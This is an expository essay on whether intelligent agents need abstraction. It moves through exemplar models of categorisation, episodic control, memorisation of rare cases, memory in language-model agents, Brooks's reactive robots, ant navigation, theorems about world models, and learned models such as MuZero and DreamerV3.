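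Suppose a category contains four drawings of faces. Each differs from an unseen average face in one feature, such as nose length, and from each of the other three drawings in two features. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the average face has a similarity of 0.3 to each stored face, or 1.2 in total. A stored face has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.09 to each of the others, or 1.27 in total. If memory blurs over time, each mismatch reduces similarity less, and the multiplier might rise to 0.5.

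| Face | Total similarity, fresh memory (0.3) | Total similarity, blurred memory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four stored faces | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| The unseen average | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| A new face that differs from the average in two features | 0.65 | 1.25 |

At first, people classify the average face almost as well as the faces they practised, and later they classify it better. Stored examples alone produce both results if the faces in other categories are about equally unlike all of these faces. Nosofsky and Johansen explain that a prototype, such as the average face, resembles many stored examples, while a practised item may closely resemble only itself.

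The theories make different predictions about other cases. Suppose one new item differs from one stored example in a single feature and from another in three, while a second new item differs from both in two. A theory that adds up evidence feature by feature treats the two items the same. Under the multiplication rule, with 0.3 for a mismatch, the first scores 0.33 and the second 0.18. Medin and Schaffer's theory fitted the results of their four experiments better than theories that add up the evidence. Medin and Schaffer denied that people need general knowledge about categories to make these judgements, but not that people have it.

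### Adding attention to the formula

Robert Nosofsky extended this theory in 1986 to features that vary by degree. In the simplest version of his model, the similarity of items x and y is

s(x, y) = exp(−c Σₘ wₘ|xₘ − yₘ|),

where xₘ and yₘ are their values on feature m. The attention weights wₘ add up to 1, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, this is still a multiplication rule.

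Suppose the hiker remembers one edible mushroom and one poisonous one, and c is 1. A new mushroom differs from the edible one by 1 unit in width and 4 in colour, and from the poisonous one by 5 in width and 1 in colour. If she gives each feature a weight of 0.5, the distances are 2.5 and 3, and the similarities are 0.082 and 0.050. The model then gives a 38 per cent chance that she will call the mushroom poisonous. If she gives colour a weight of 0.8 and width 0.2, the distances become 3.4 and 1.8, and the chance rises to 83 per cent, even though her memories are the same.

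### Repeating what worked

An agent can also choose actions by recalling similar cases. *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (Lengyel and Dayan, 2007) proposed a strategy called episodic control. The agent stores any sequence of actions that led to an unusually large reward and repeats it whenever it reaches a state in that sequence.

Lengyel and Dayan compared the episodic agent with a planner that builds a model from all its experience and searches ahead. With perfect computation, the planner did better. But when they added random errors to its estimates, to represent limited computing power, the episodic agent did better at first. With more experience, the episodic agent hardly improved and the planner overtook it. A planner with little experience estimates only small differences between the values of its actions, so a small error easily changes which one looks best. The episodic agent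 avoids this problem because it doesn't do this calculation. Its advantage lasted longer when each action could lead to a greater number of states. Lengyel and Dayan chose the size of the errors themselves, so we can't infer from the simulations how long the advantage would last in an animal.

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, applied the idea to video games. For each state and action, their program stores the highest total reward it has obtained afterwards. In a new state, it estimates the value of each action from the 11 most similar states in which it took that action. In all five Atari games they tested, the program learned faster at first than neural networks trained by trial and error. The program can repeat a success immediately, whereas the networks adjust their weights only slightly after each experience and need many repetitions before a success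 changes their behaviour much.

The Atari games suited this method because they involve no chance and the same situations often recur. Depending on the game, between 10 and 60 per cent of the program's situations exactly matched stored ones. In three-dimensional mazes, fewer than 0.1 per cent did, but the program still quickly learned to collect apples.

Neural networks eventually overtook episodic control at collecting apples and in two of the Atari games. As the episodic program improved, its games grew longer and each one brought relatively less new experience. The networks could also apply what they had learned to situations less like the ones they had met. Episodic control also does badly when outcomes depend on chance, because the stored value of an action can never fall. Suppose wading across the river gets the hiker home early one time in ten and otherwise sweeps her downstream. After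 one successful crossing, she would keep wading no matter how often it failed.

### Why rare cases are worth memorising

Summaries tend to leave out rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows how much this can reduce accuracy. By his definition, a program memorises the label of a training example if it gives the right label after training on the full set, but probably wouldn't if that example were left out of training.

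Suppose a program learns from 50,000 photographs of 50,000 possible kinds, such as one species of bird seen from below. The most common kind is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17 per cent of the photographs will then be the only one of their kind. Some of these kinds are so rare that memorising their photographs is useless. Others each make up about one in 50,000 photographs, and together they are common enough to matter. The program can't distinguish the two from a single photograph, so it has to memorise all the single examples to get the useful ones. If there are ten possible labels, memorising none of these single examples raises the error rate from about 15 per cent to about 22 per cent.

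This argument depends on the assumption that the program can't infer the labels of rare kinds from common ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Feldman cites some practical evidence from methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. On photographs of house numbers, the same kind of model was right 82.7 per cent of the time with such a method and 92.8 per cent without it. These methods also add noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

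Feldman's result is better evidence against very compact descriptions than against abstraction. Memorising one photograph of a rare bird helps only if the program treats other photographs of that bird in the same way, so it still has to group them. But the number of cases it has to memorise grows with the number of rare kinds, and compressing the program can reduce its accuracy most on these kinds. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a program can also use rare things it has memorised to handle new combinations of them.

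### Stored experience in AI agents

An agent that summarises its experience too early may discard information it needs later. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, give the example of rats that ignored the food in a maze when they weren't hungry, but ran straight to it later when they were. They argue that neural networks often fail to learn information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, although it can answer easily when the sentence is in its prompt.

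Lampinen and colleagues gave their models access to stored training experiences, which improved performance on many tests of this kind. The models didn't need to work out in advance what a later task would require. But the experimenters used an "oracle" that reliably supplied relevant experiences, so the results don't show that an agent could find them itself. *CAST* (2026) notes that similarity searches often fail to distinguish similar items from identical ones. For example, a search for what someone said about a particular dance piece may return a remark that they love dancing.

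Many AI agents built on language models write general lessons from their experience and keep revising them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, compared this with keeping the original records. They used 19 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, all of which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the same puzzles, with access to the correct solutions, and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53 per cent of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it solved every one, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the decline.

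The lessons failed partly because the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and partly because it didn't record when each lesson applied. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose what to keep, the agents mostly kept original records. These agents were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn every experience into lessons, and just as accurate as agents that could not write lessons at all.

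Stronger agents had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let agents based on four recent models manage their own memories over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined, and three finished no better than they had been without memory.

Well-made summaries can still be better than records. In a test where agents operated simulated apps, one model completed 66 per cent of its tasks without memory, 73 per cent with the original records, and 76 per cent with lessons written using correct solutions. Three other sets of lessons gave only 65 to 68 per cent. So these experiments mainly show that current language models are poor at summarising repeatedly. They also don't show that an agent can do without abstraction, because the model that reads the records may have learned abstractions during training.

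Zhang and colleagues think agents will eventually need abstractions, because collections of records keep growing and the records are hard to recombine for new problems. Their experiments don't test this prediction, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) also says that memories made of raw records typically fail by growing uncontrollably. They collect irrelevant material and private details, and become harder to use.

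### Which features make two cases alike?

An agent that stores examples still needs a way to judge which ones are similar. If a robot compares photographs of chessboards pixel by pixel, moving the lamp may change the picture more than moving a pawn. The robot would then recall a board with the same lighting instead of one with the same position. To find useful examples, it has to give more weight to the pieces than to the light. Giving a feature no weight is a state abstraction, because the agent then treats examples that differ only in that feature as identical.

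The robot also needs the number of relevant features to be small. If each feature has ten levels, ten features have 10 billion combinations and eleven have 100 billion. The 76 billion images that a camera records in eighty years could cover every combination of at most ten features. Real scenes contain only a small share of the possible combinations, so stored examples can handle more features than this calculation suggests. But they are useful only where most new cases closely match a stored example on the relevant features.

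Theories of stored examples usually assume that people select among an item's features. Nosofsky and Johansen treat similarity as dependent on attention. Medin and Schaffer's theory also allows for selection during storage, so it doesn't require a complete record of each item. For example, someone who thinks that colour decides the category may remember little about an item's shape.

Blundell and colleagues' program also simplifies images before comparing them. It reduces each one from 7,056 pixels to 64 numbers, because storing the original frames would have taken more than 300 gigabytes. In one version, each number is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels, so nobody has chosen which details matter. On most of the Atari games, this worked about as well as features learned by a neural network. The random version is compact but hardly an abstraction in itself, because it roughly preserves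 the distances between images whatever the task. Blundell and colleagues expected it to work less well where lighting or a moving background changes the image without affecting the reward.

The need to choose features is a strong objection to the claim that an agent with stored examples needs no abstraction at all, but a much weaker argument for compact storage. The hiker can ignore a mushroom's width when judging whether it is poisonous, and consider it when judging whether it will fit in her pan. If she had stored only a summary based on colour, she couldn't answer the second question.

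### Abstraction at recall

*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) shows how an agent could form abstractions only when it needs them. Hintzman's model, MINERVA 2, stores every experience as a separate list of features, each coded as +1, −1, or 0 if unknown. A cue activates all the lists at once, in proportion to the cube of their similarity to it. Cubing gives close matches much more weight, so a list with a similarity of 0.8 gets 64 times the activation of one with 0.2. The model then multiplies each list by its activation and adds the results feature by feature.

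If the four stored faces share a category name, a cue containing only that name activates them equally. Suppose +1 stands for the average face's value on each feature. Three of the stored faces have +1 on any given feature and one has −1, so the total is positive for all four features. The model therefore produces the average face without ever having stored it. A narrower cue activates fewer examples and gives a more specific answer, so the same stored examples can supply summaries at many levels of detail.

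This model shows that producing a summary doesn't require having stored one. The model still starts with a set of basic properties, which Hintzman assumes to be innate and far fewer than a person's experiences. It therefore requires a limited vocabulary of features, but not a small memory or a fixed set of categories. If grouping at recall counts as abstraction, the model abstracts, but a definition that broad makes it hard to test the claim that intelligence requires abstraction.

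An agent that summarises at recall does more work for each decision. Comparing a new image with 76 billion stored ones, at 64 numbers each, takes about five trillion multiplications. Modern computers can do that quickly, but repeating it at every step of a long search would be much slower than using a summary made earlier. An agent with plenty of storage and few decisions to make has less reason to summarise in advance.

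### Combining examples with summaries

Psychologists haven't settled whether people store prototypes or examples, partly because a model that stores examples and has adjustable attention can reproduce much of the behavior that seemed to require a stored summary. Some models combine the two. Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published one of these, SUSTAIN, in 2004. It groups similar items into clusters and adds a new cluster when an item doesn't fit the existing ones. A regular category may need only one cluster, which acts as a prototype, while an exception gets its own.

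Brains may also combine a fast memory for individual events, in the hippocampus, with slower learning of general patterns, in the neocortex. In this theory of complementary learning systems, which Lampinen and colleagues build on, the hippocampus can store something new without disturbing general knowledge, and the neocortex can absorb it gradually. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) makes a similar argument for combining tables of past successes with slower neural networks in game-playing programs.

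Another way to combine examples with abstractions is to group the stored cases. *Model-Free Episodic Control with State Aggregation* (2020) does this by adding state abstraction to Blundell and colleagues' method. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most agents based on language models already use at least two kinds of memory, and the difficult question is when a record of one event should become general knowledge. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes one program, ExpeL, that keeps successful attempts as examples and also writes lessons from its experience.

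An agent that keeps both lessons and the cases behind them can check each lesson against its cases. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system in which a language model records evidence from each attempt alongside the lessons it draws, and notes when each lesson applies and when it doesn't. Noting these conditions addresses one of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found, because their agents' lessons often lost them. Storing the evidence as well as the lessons makes the agent's memory less compact.

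## Can an agent act well without an internal model?

An agent wouldn't need to store cases or lessons internally if it could see everything it needed to know whenever it had to act. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. On this view, a robot doesn't need an internal description of its surroundings if it senses them in the right way and often enough.

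Brooks also thought that AI researchers had been doing the hardest part of the work for their programs. In a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, he complained that researchers chose how to describe a problem and left the program little to do except search. In a well-known puzzle, for example, a monkey has to reach some hanging bananas, and the programmer describes the room in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. The monkey would need a different description to decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks called the kind of abstraction used to choose these descriptions the essence of intelligence. His complaint resembles Konidaris's point that AlphaZero's designers gave it the chessboard.

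Brooks also argued from evolution. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, humans about 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred from these dates that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move, sense and react. He recognised that the dates also fit the opposite view, that the invention of symbols sped everything up. He rejected that view because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his, so his case depends mostly on the robots.

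### A robot in three layers

Brooks's first robot, Allen, used sonar echoes to measure its distance from objects. The lowest of its controller's three layers treated each echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. For example, a wall one metre to the left would push Allen to the right with a strength of 1, and a wall two metres to the right would push it to the left with a strength of ¼. Allen moved in the direction of the combined push if it was strong enough. A separate reflex stopped it when something was directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room and scurried away from anyone who approached.

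The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading and added it to the pushes from obstacles. The result replaced the direction from the lowest layer, but the stopping reflex worked as before. The third layer used the sonar to find a distant place and replaced the random heading with one towards that place. Obstacles could still push Allen off course, so this layer also measured how the robot had moved and corrected the heading.

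A higher layer takes control by tapping into a wire that carries a lower layer's messages. In Brooks's later version of the design, each message from the higher layer travels along that wire and blocks the lower layer's messages for about a twelfth of a second. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower one regains control. Brooks could therefore add a new ability without changing the layers that already worked.

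A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks, although its behaviours sent each other no messages. One behaviour steered the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If someone put a can in its hand, Herbert carried on as if it had found the can itself. It could do this because no part of its program depended on a particular event coming next.

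Another of the robots, Toto, did build a map. Whenever it detected a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, it assigned a behaviour to that landmark and linked it to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread along these links and guided the robot there. Brooks presented Toto as evidence that his approach could handle maps, but Toto's network is a compact internal model, since it represents places by a few landmarks. A later history of the debate, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as saying he had never ruled out partial models of the world. He objected to the complete, objective models that other researchers wanted.

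### Catching a ball

People seem to use a simple reactive rule to catch a high ball. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that a fielder can rely on the tangent of the angle at which he looks up at the ball, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him. The fielder doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed and direction or calculate where it will land.

Suppose a ball flies straight towards the fielder, stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the batter. If the fielder stands still, and we ignore air resistance and his height, the tangent changes as follows.

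| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres (the ball will pass over him) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 metres (the ball will reach him) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 75 metres (the ball will land in front of him) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of his angle of gaze rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, he has to run back, and if the rise slows down, he has to run forward. The rise is also steady if he is running at the constant speed that gets him to the landing place when the ball arrives. He can therefore catch the ball by watching it and adjusting his speed to keep the rise steady. This keeps his angle of gaze between 0 and 90 degrees until the ball arrives. Psychologists call this kind of rule the gaze heuristic.

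In 1996, the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders running forwards and backwards to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent of their gaze's angle above the horizontal rising steadily as they watched the ball. Fielders can follow this rule without knowing where or when the ball will land, and it brings them to the right place at the right moment. It also works when air resistance changes the ball's path, because they keep correcting their speed.

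A fielder who predicted the landing place might run much like one who followed the gaze rule, so in 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the two explanations against each other. They had players catch balls in virtual reality and changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players' running matched the gaze rule, not the prediction of a landing place. This is good evidence that people can do a fast and difficult task without simulating the ball's flight. But the rule works only while the fielder keeps watching the ball, so it can't guide one who turns his back to run.

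### How desert ants get home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* may have to find a nest they can't see. They search for food alone, often on flat ground with few landmarks. Their outward path can wind over a long distance, but once they find food they walk home in a nearly straight line. If an experimenter picks up an ant at the food and releases it elsewhere, the ant walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food, then starts searching for the nest.

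The ant must therefore have stored something about its journey. It keeps a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest, a process biologists call path integration. If it walks 30 metres north and then 40 metres east, for instance, the nest is 50 metres away to the south-west. The ant gets its directions from the sky, mainly from the pattern of polarised light. Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner showed in 1988 that ants make small, systematic errors on routes with turns, which suggests that they use a simple approximation instead of adding up the parts of the route exactly.

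In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how the ants measure distance by changing the length of their legs after they had walked ten metres to a feeder. On the way home, ants with stilts made of pig bristle walked about 15 metres before they searched for the nest, while ants with shortened legs walked less than six. When the ants made the journeys both out and back on their altered legs, they judged the distance correctly. They evidently measured distance by their steps.

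This evidence counts against the purely reactive view, because nothing the displaced ant senses can reveal how far it has left to walk. But it also shows that an agent may need to store very little. Sixteen bits can record a direction to within about a degree and a distance of up to 255 metres to the nearest metre. The correct direction and distance home are the same for all outward routes that end at the same place, so the ant's estimate is an abstraction of its journey. It is also a minimal model, since the ant can work out how each step changes its position relative to the nest.

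### Tasks that go beyond the senses

Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks, accepts that perception can guide a surprising range of behaviour without concepts. Kirsh's example is a jigsaw puzzle. The player doesn't have to plan ahead, because they can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it or trying it, and a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of later ones.

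Many human activities require more than reacting to the immediate surroundings. Kirsh lists predicting what other people will do, preparing for events beyond the range of the senses, following advice given from a different point of view, solving problems, and creative activities such as conversation and music. For example, someone making tea for guests has to know how many are coming before laying out the cups. Someone making room for a pot in a full refrigerator has to consider how moving one item affects the space for the others.

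An agent can sometimes solve such problems by trial and error in the world. If the pot doesn't fit, the agent can take everything out and start again. Kirsh points out that an agent retracing its steps has to recognise places from the opposite side, unless it leaves markers along the way. Trial and error is also useless if a mistake is irreversible, as when the hiker steps onto a bridge that can't bear her weight.

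Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, concluded that scepticism about representation had gone further than the evidence and arguments supported. The problems they called "representation-hungry" include those about things that are absent or don't exist, and those that require an agent to respond in the same way to things that share only an abstract property. For example, a hiker who wants "anything that could get me across the river" could use a fallen trunk, a row of stones or a boat, which have no shape or colour in common.

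An agent doesn't always need an internal representation to act on something absent. Some ants find a distant nest by following a scent trail, so the information they need is on the ground in front of them. Whether an agent must store information depends on what its surroundings preserve. Abstract properties, such as being a means of crossing, are a harder case for Brooks. A designer could give a robot separate detectors for trunks, stones and boats, but it would miss a new means of crossing, such as a rope. To recognise the rope as one, the robot would have to work out what it could do with the rope.

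### Is selective sensing abstraction?

Brooks's robots may lack detailed models, but they ignore far more of their surroundings than most model-builders do. He built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, that avoided obstacles and chased moving objects. Each car had four sensors, each reporting only whether something was within a certain distance, so the sensors could distinguish at most 16 situations at any moment. These readings amount to a state abstraction. The fielder similarly reduces the ball's flight to a tangent that is speeding up, slowing down or rising steadily.

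Kirsh points out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that correspond to whole classes of sensor readings, and often to real features of the surroundings, such as edges. If that is enough for representation, the robots have representations. But Kirsh requires more of a concept. An agent with the concept "red" can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider whether some other object might be red.

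Brooks's complaint about AI researchers therefore also applies to his own work. A robot might recognise doors by two of their corners, but someone first has to discover that those corners are a reliable sign of a door. Kirsh considers finding such signs one of the hardest problems for designers of these robots. Just as the programmer chose the objects and relations that mattered in the monkey puzzle, the designer of Brooks's robots chose the sensor signals that mattered, and evolution presumably did the same for the ant.

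If every selective sensor counts as an abstraction, the claim that agents need abstraction is trivially true of these robots, as it is of a thermostat. A more demanding test is whether an agent can use the same grouping for a new purpose. A robot that picks up cola cans by detecting a streak of red would fail this test if it had to pick up coffee cups. Kirsh thinks representations let an agent see what the two tasks have in common. Reactive agents therefore show that narrow competence doesn't require a detailed model or reusable concepts, but not that an agent can act well without treating different situations alike.

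### What the good regulator theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to prove that every successful agent has a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider regulators, which respond to the state of a system to control some outcome. Their theorem concerns regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. A more successful regulator makes the outcome more predictable, which means the outcome has lower entropy (the average number of bits needed to identify it).

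Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and a house has a heater that can run on high or low. The house is at 20 degrees if the heater is on high in cold weather or on low in mild weather. It is at 12 degrees if the heater is on low in cold weather, and at 28 if it is on high in mild weather. A regulator that always picks the right setting keeps the house at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If the regulator instead tosses a coin in cold weather, the house is at 12 degrees a quarter of the time and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits.

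The theorem generalises this example. Among the most successful regulators, the simplest ones set their action as a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function could be trivial, assigning the same action to every state. If a cellar stayed at ten degrees whatever the weather with its heater off, the rule "always off" would count as a model of the cellar.

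Even when the action varies, the function gives only the action to take, not what would happen otherwise. Someone who knew only the rule "high when cold, low when mild" couldn't work out how warm the house would be with the heater off. The hiker's table of best actions would also count as a model in this sense. Low entropy also doesn't mean the outcome is desirable, because a house always at five degrees is just as predictable as one always at 20. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that people dispute whether the 1970 paper proves what its title claims. According to *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez has also questioned this.

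### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and observes the state fully. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

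The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions according to that goal and what has happened so far, without randomising. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

An observer can then work out the transition probabilities by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose the hiker gets across a certain wet stone with probability 0.7. The observer asks her to try the stone 100 times, returning to it after each attempt. She can meet the goal either by first raising her left hand and then succeeding at most k times, or by first raising her right hand and then succeeding more than k times. The observer only needs to see which hand she raises.

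If k is 50, a hiker who makes the best choice raises her right hand, because she will probably succeed more than 50 times. If k is 90, she raises her left. As the observer increases k one step at a time, the hiker switches hands at 70, the median number of successes. The observer subtracts a half and divides by 100 to estimate the probability of success as 0.695. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers an approximate model of the whole environment. A less reliable hiker may switch a little too early or too late, but even if δ is 0.5, she has to switch between 68 and 72.

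If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in its estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 for a depth of 101 and 0.0075 for a depth of 10,001, so a hundred times as many subgoals reduce it to a tenth. If the guarantee holds for deep enough goals, even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model encoded in its choices. The bound is less informative about rare events. If p is 0.01, the error at a depth of 101 can be about 0.015, which is larger than p itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the event can happen.

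The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only goals it can reach in one step. If the hiker just wants to be across the stone after her next move, she only has to know that stepping on it gives her a better chance than her other moves, whether that chance is 0.7 or 0.07. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything definite about any transition probability from such choices, even when they are perfect. The theorem also doesn't apply to the fielder or the ant, whose rules serve a single kind of goal, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that some animals and robots act well with very little internal representation.

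Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the recovered model's average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. But these agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that already exists. Only the proof covers agents that learn without an explicit model, though Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems of this kind learn implicit ones.

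### Having a model and having a compact one

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a model. They acknowledge, however, that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment. The model is "in" the agent only in the sense that an observer can calculate it from the agent's choices. A gigantic table with a row for every combination of goal and history would also contain a model in this sense, because an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from its rows for the two bets. Yet the table would store every case separately and never predict anything.

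Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent also has little reason to drop details. A goal can involve any detailed state, so an agent that merged two states would do badly at goals that required it to reach one and not the other. In the hiker's forest of eight million states, with four actions and four possible results of each, the model would contain 128 million probabilities. A short set of rules might generate all of them, so the model could still be described in few bits. But such rules exist only if the forest is regular enough, which the theorem doesn't assume.

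An agent with less detailed goals can have a less detailed model. If the hiker only wanted to travel between her six regions, and the regions themselves met the theorem's assumptions about states, the same proof would apply to them. With four actions, her choices would then have to encode at most 144 probabilities. She would need more knowledge if the environment itself could change. Richens and colleagues report an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. The theorems only require the knowledge an agent needs for its goals and surroundings, so any further reason to keep that knowledge compact has to come from limits on the agent's memory, time and experience.

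## Do today's AI systems succeed by abstracting?

The theorem about general agents doesn't establish whether the knowledge behind an agent's choices takes a compact form. AI systems are well suited to studying this question because researchers can read every number inside many of them and rerun them at will. Whether designers have to supply a system's abstractions is a separate question from whether the system forms its own. AlphaZero's designers, for example, supplied the array that represents the chessboard. A program that started from camera images might learn an equivalent representation, or it might play well without one.

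### Abstractions that designers stopped supplying

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit large amounts of computation have proved the most effective by a wide margin. Researchers tend to assume that the available computation is fixed, in which case building in human knowledge makes sense. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a simpler method that uses far more of it can overtake the handcrafted one soon after a typical project ends. In 1997, for example, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, while many researchers were still trying to encode how people understand the game.

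Sutton argues against designing abstractions by hand, but not against having them. In a passage quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, he calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and says that designers should build in only the methods that can find good approximations. His evidence is historical, and it doesn't show that built-in abstractions are useless to someone who has to do the job with the computer they have today.

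MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, shows how a program can take over some of this work. AlphaZero used the rules of chess to work out the position after each possible move. MuZero replaces the rules with three learned functions (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*). An encoder turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function estimates which actions are promising in a hidden state and how much reward lies ahead. MuZero plans by applying the dynamics function repeatedly, so it doesn't need to predict what future boards or screens will look like.

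Training adjusts all three functions together until the predicted rewards, values and moves match the results of play and of the search. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so MuZero can treat two screens alike if they lead to the same rewards and choices, much as the value rule does. Unlike that rule, MuZero doesn't have to solve the game first, because it learns its hidden states and values at the same time. It matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

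MuZero's hidden states are compact for some games but not others. For Atari, the encoder reduces 32 recent frames and actions, about 1.2 million numbers, to 9,216. For chess, the hidden state has 16,384 numbers, although a board has only 64 squares. MuZero's designers still gave it the board as an array.

MuZero's hidden states also have a narrow purpose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's predictions became unreliable for policies unlike those it had trained on, which limits how much it can improve by planning further. Similarly, in the column grid, an abstraction that supported the best policy for one task didn't carry over to the next.

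### Predicting outcomes without predicting pixels

DreamerV3 learns states that keep more detail. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress each image into a short code, predict the next code from the agent's history and actions, and reconstruct the image from the code. The agent then improves its policy by training on sequences of codes that the network predicts. In an early version, the code had 32 places with 32 possible symbols each, or 160 bits, compared with 98,304 bits for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. But the agent also keeps a memory of earlier steps that can contain thousands of numbers.

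DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Reaching a diamond takes a long chain of steps, such as gathering wood, building a table and making better pickaxes. DreamerV3 learned its own state abstraction, but its designers supplied part of the action abstraction by rewarding each of 12 milestones and letting the agent craft a tool with a single action.

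Hafner and colleagues also found that performance fell much further when they stopped the code from learning to reconstruct images than when they stopped it from learning to predict rewards. A likely reason is that every image provides something to learn from, while rewards may be rare. So a learning agent may do better with a code that keeps more information than its current task requires.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's model of the same name on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict an internal representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. Unlike a network that has to fill in the missing pixels, one trained this way can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

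The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, which predicts how a robot arm's movements will change the representation. The robot receives a photograph of its goal, simulates many movements with this network, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the photograph's representation. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the robots picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Planning each movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video.

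But V-JEPA 2's representation of an image has more dimensions than the image itself. An image from the robot's camera has 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers, while its representation has 360,448. If the representation makes planning easier, it must be because of the details it keeps and how it arranges them. People also divided the task of picking up and placing objects into stages for the robot by supplying photographs of intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup.

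More recent systems need less of this help. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues described in late 2025, learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, but it obtained a diamond in fewer than one in a hundred test games.

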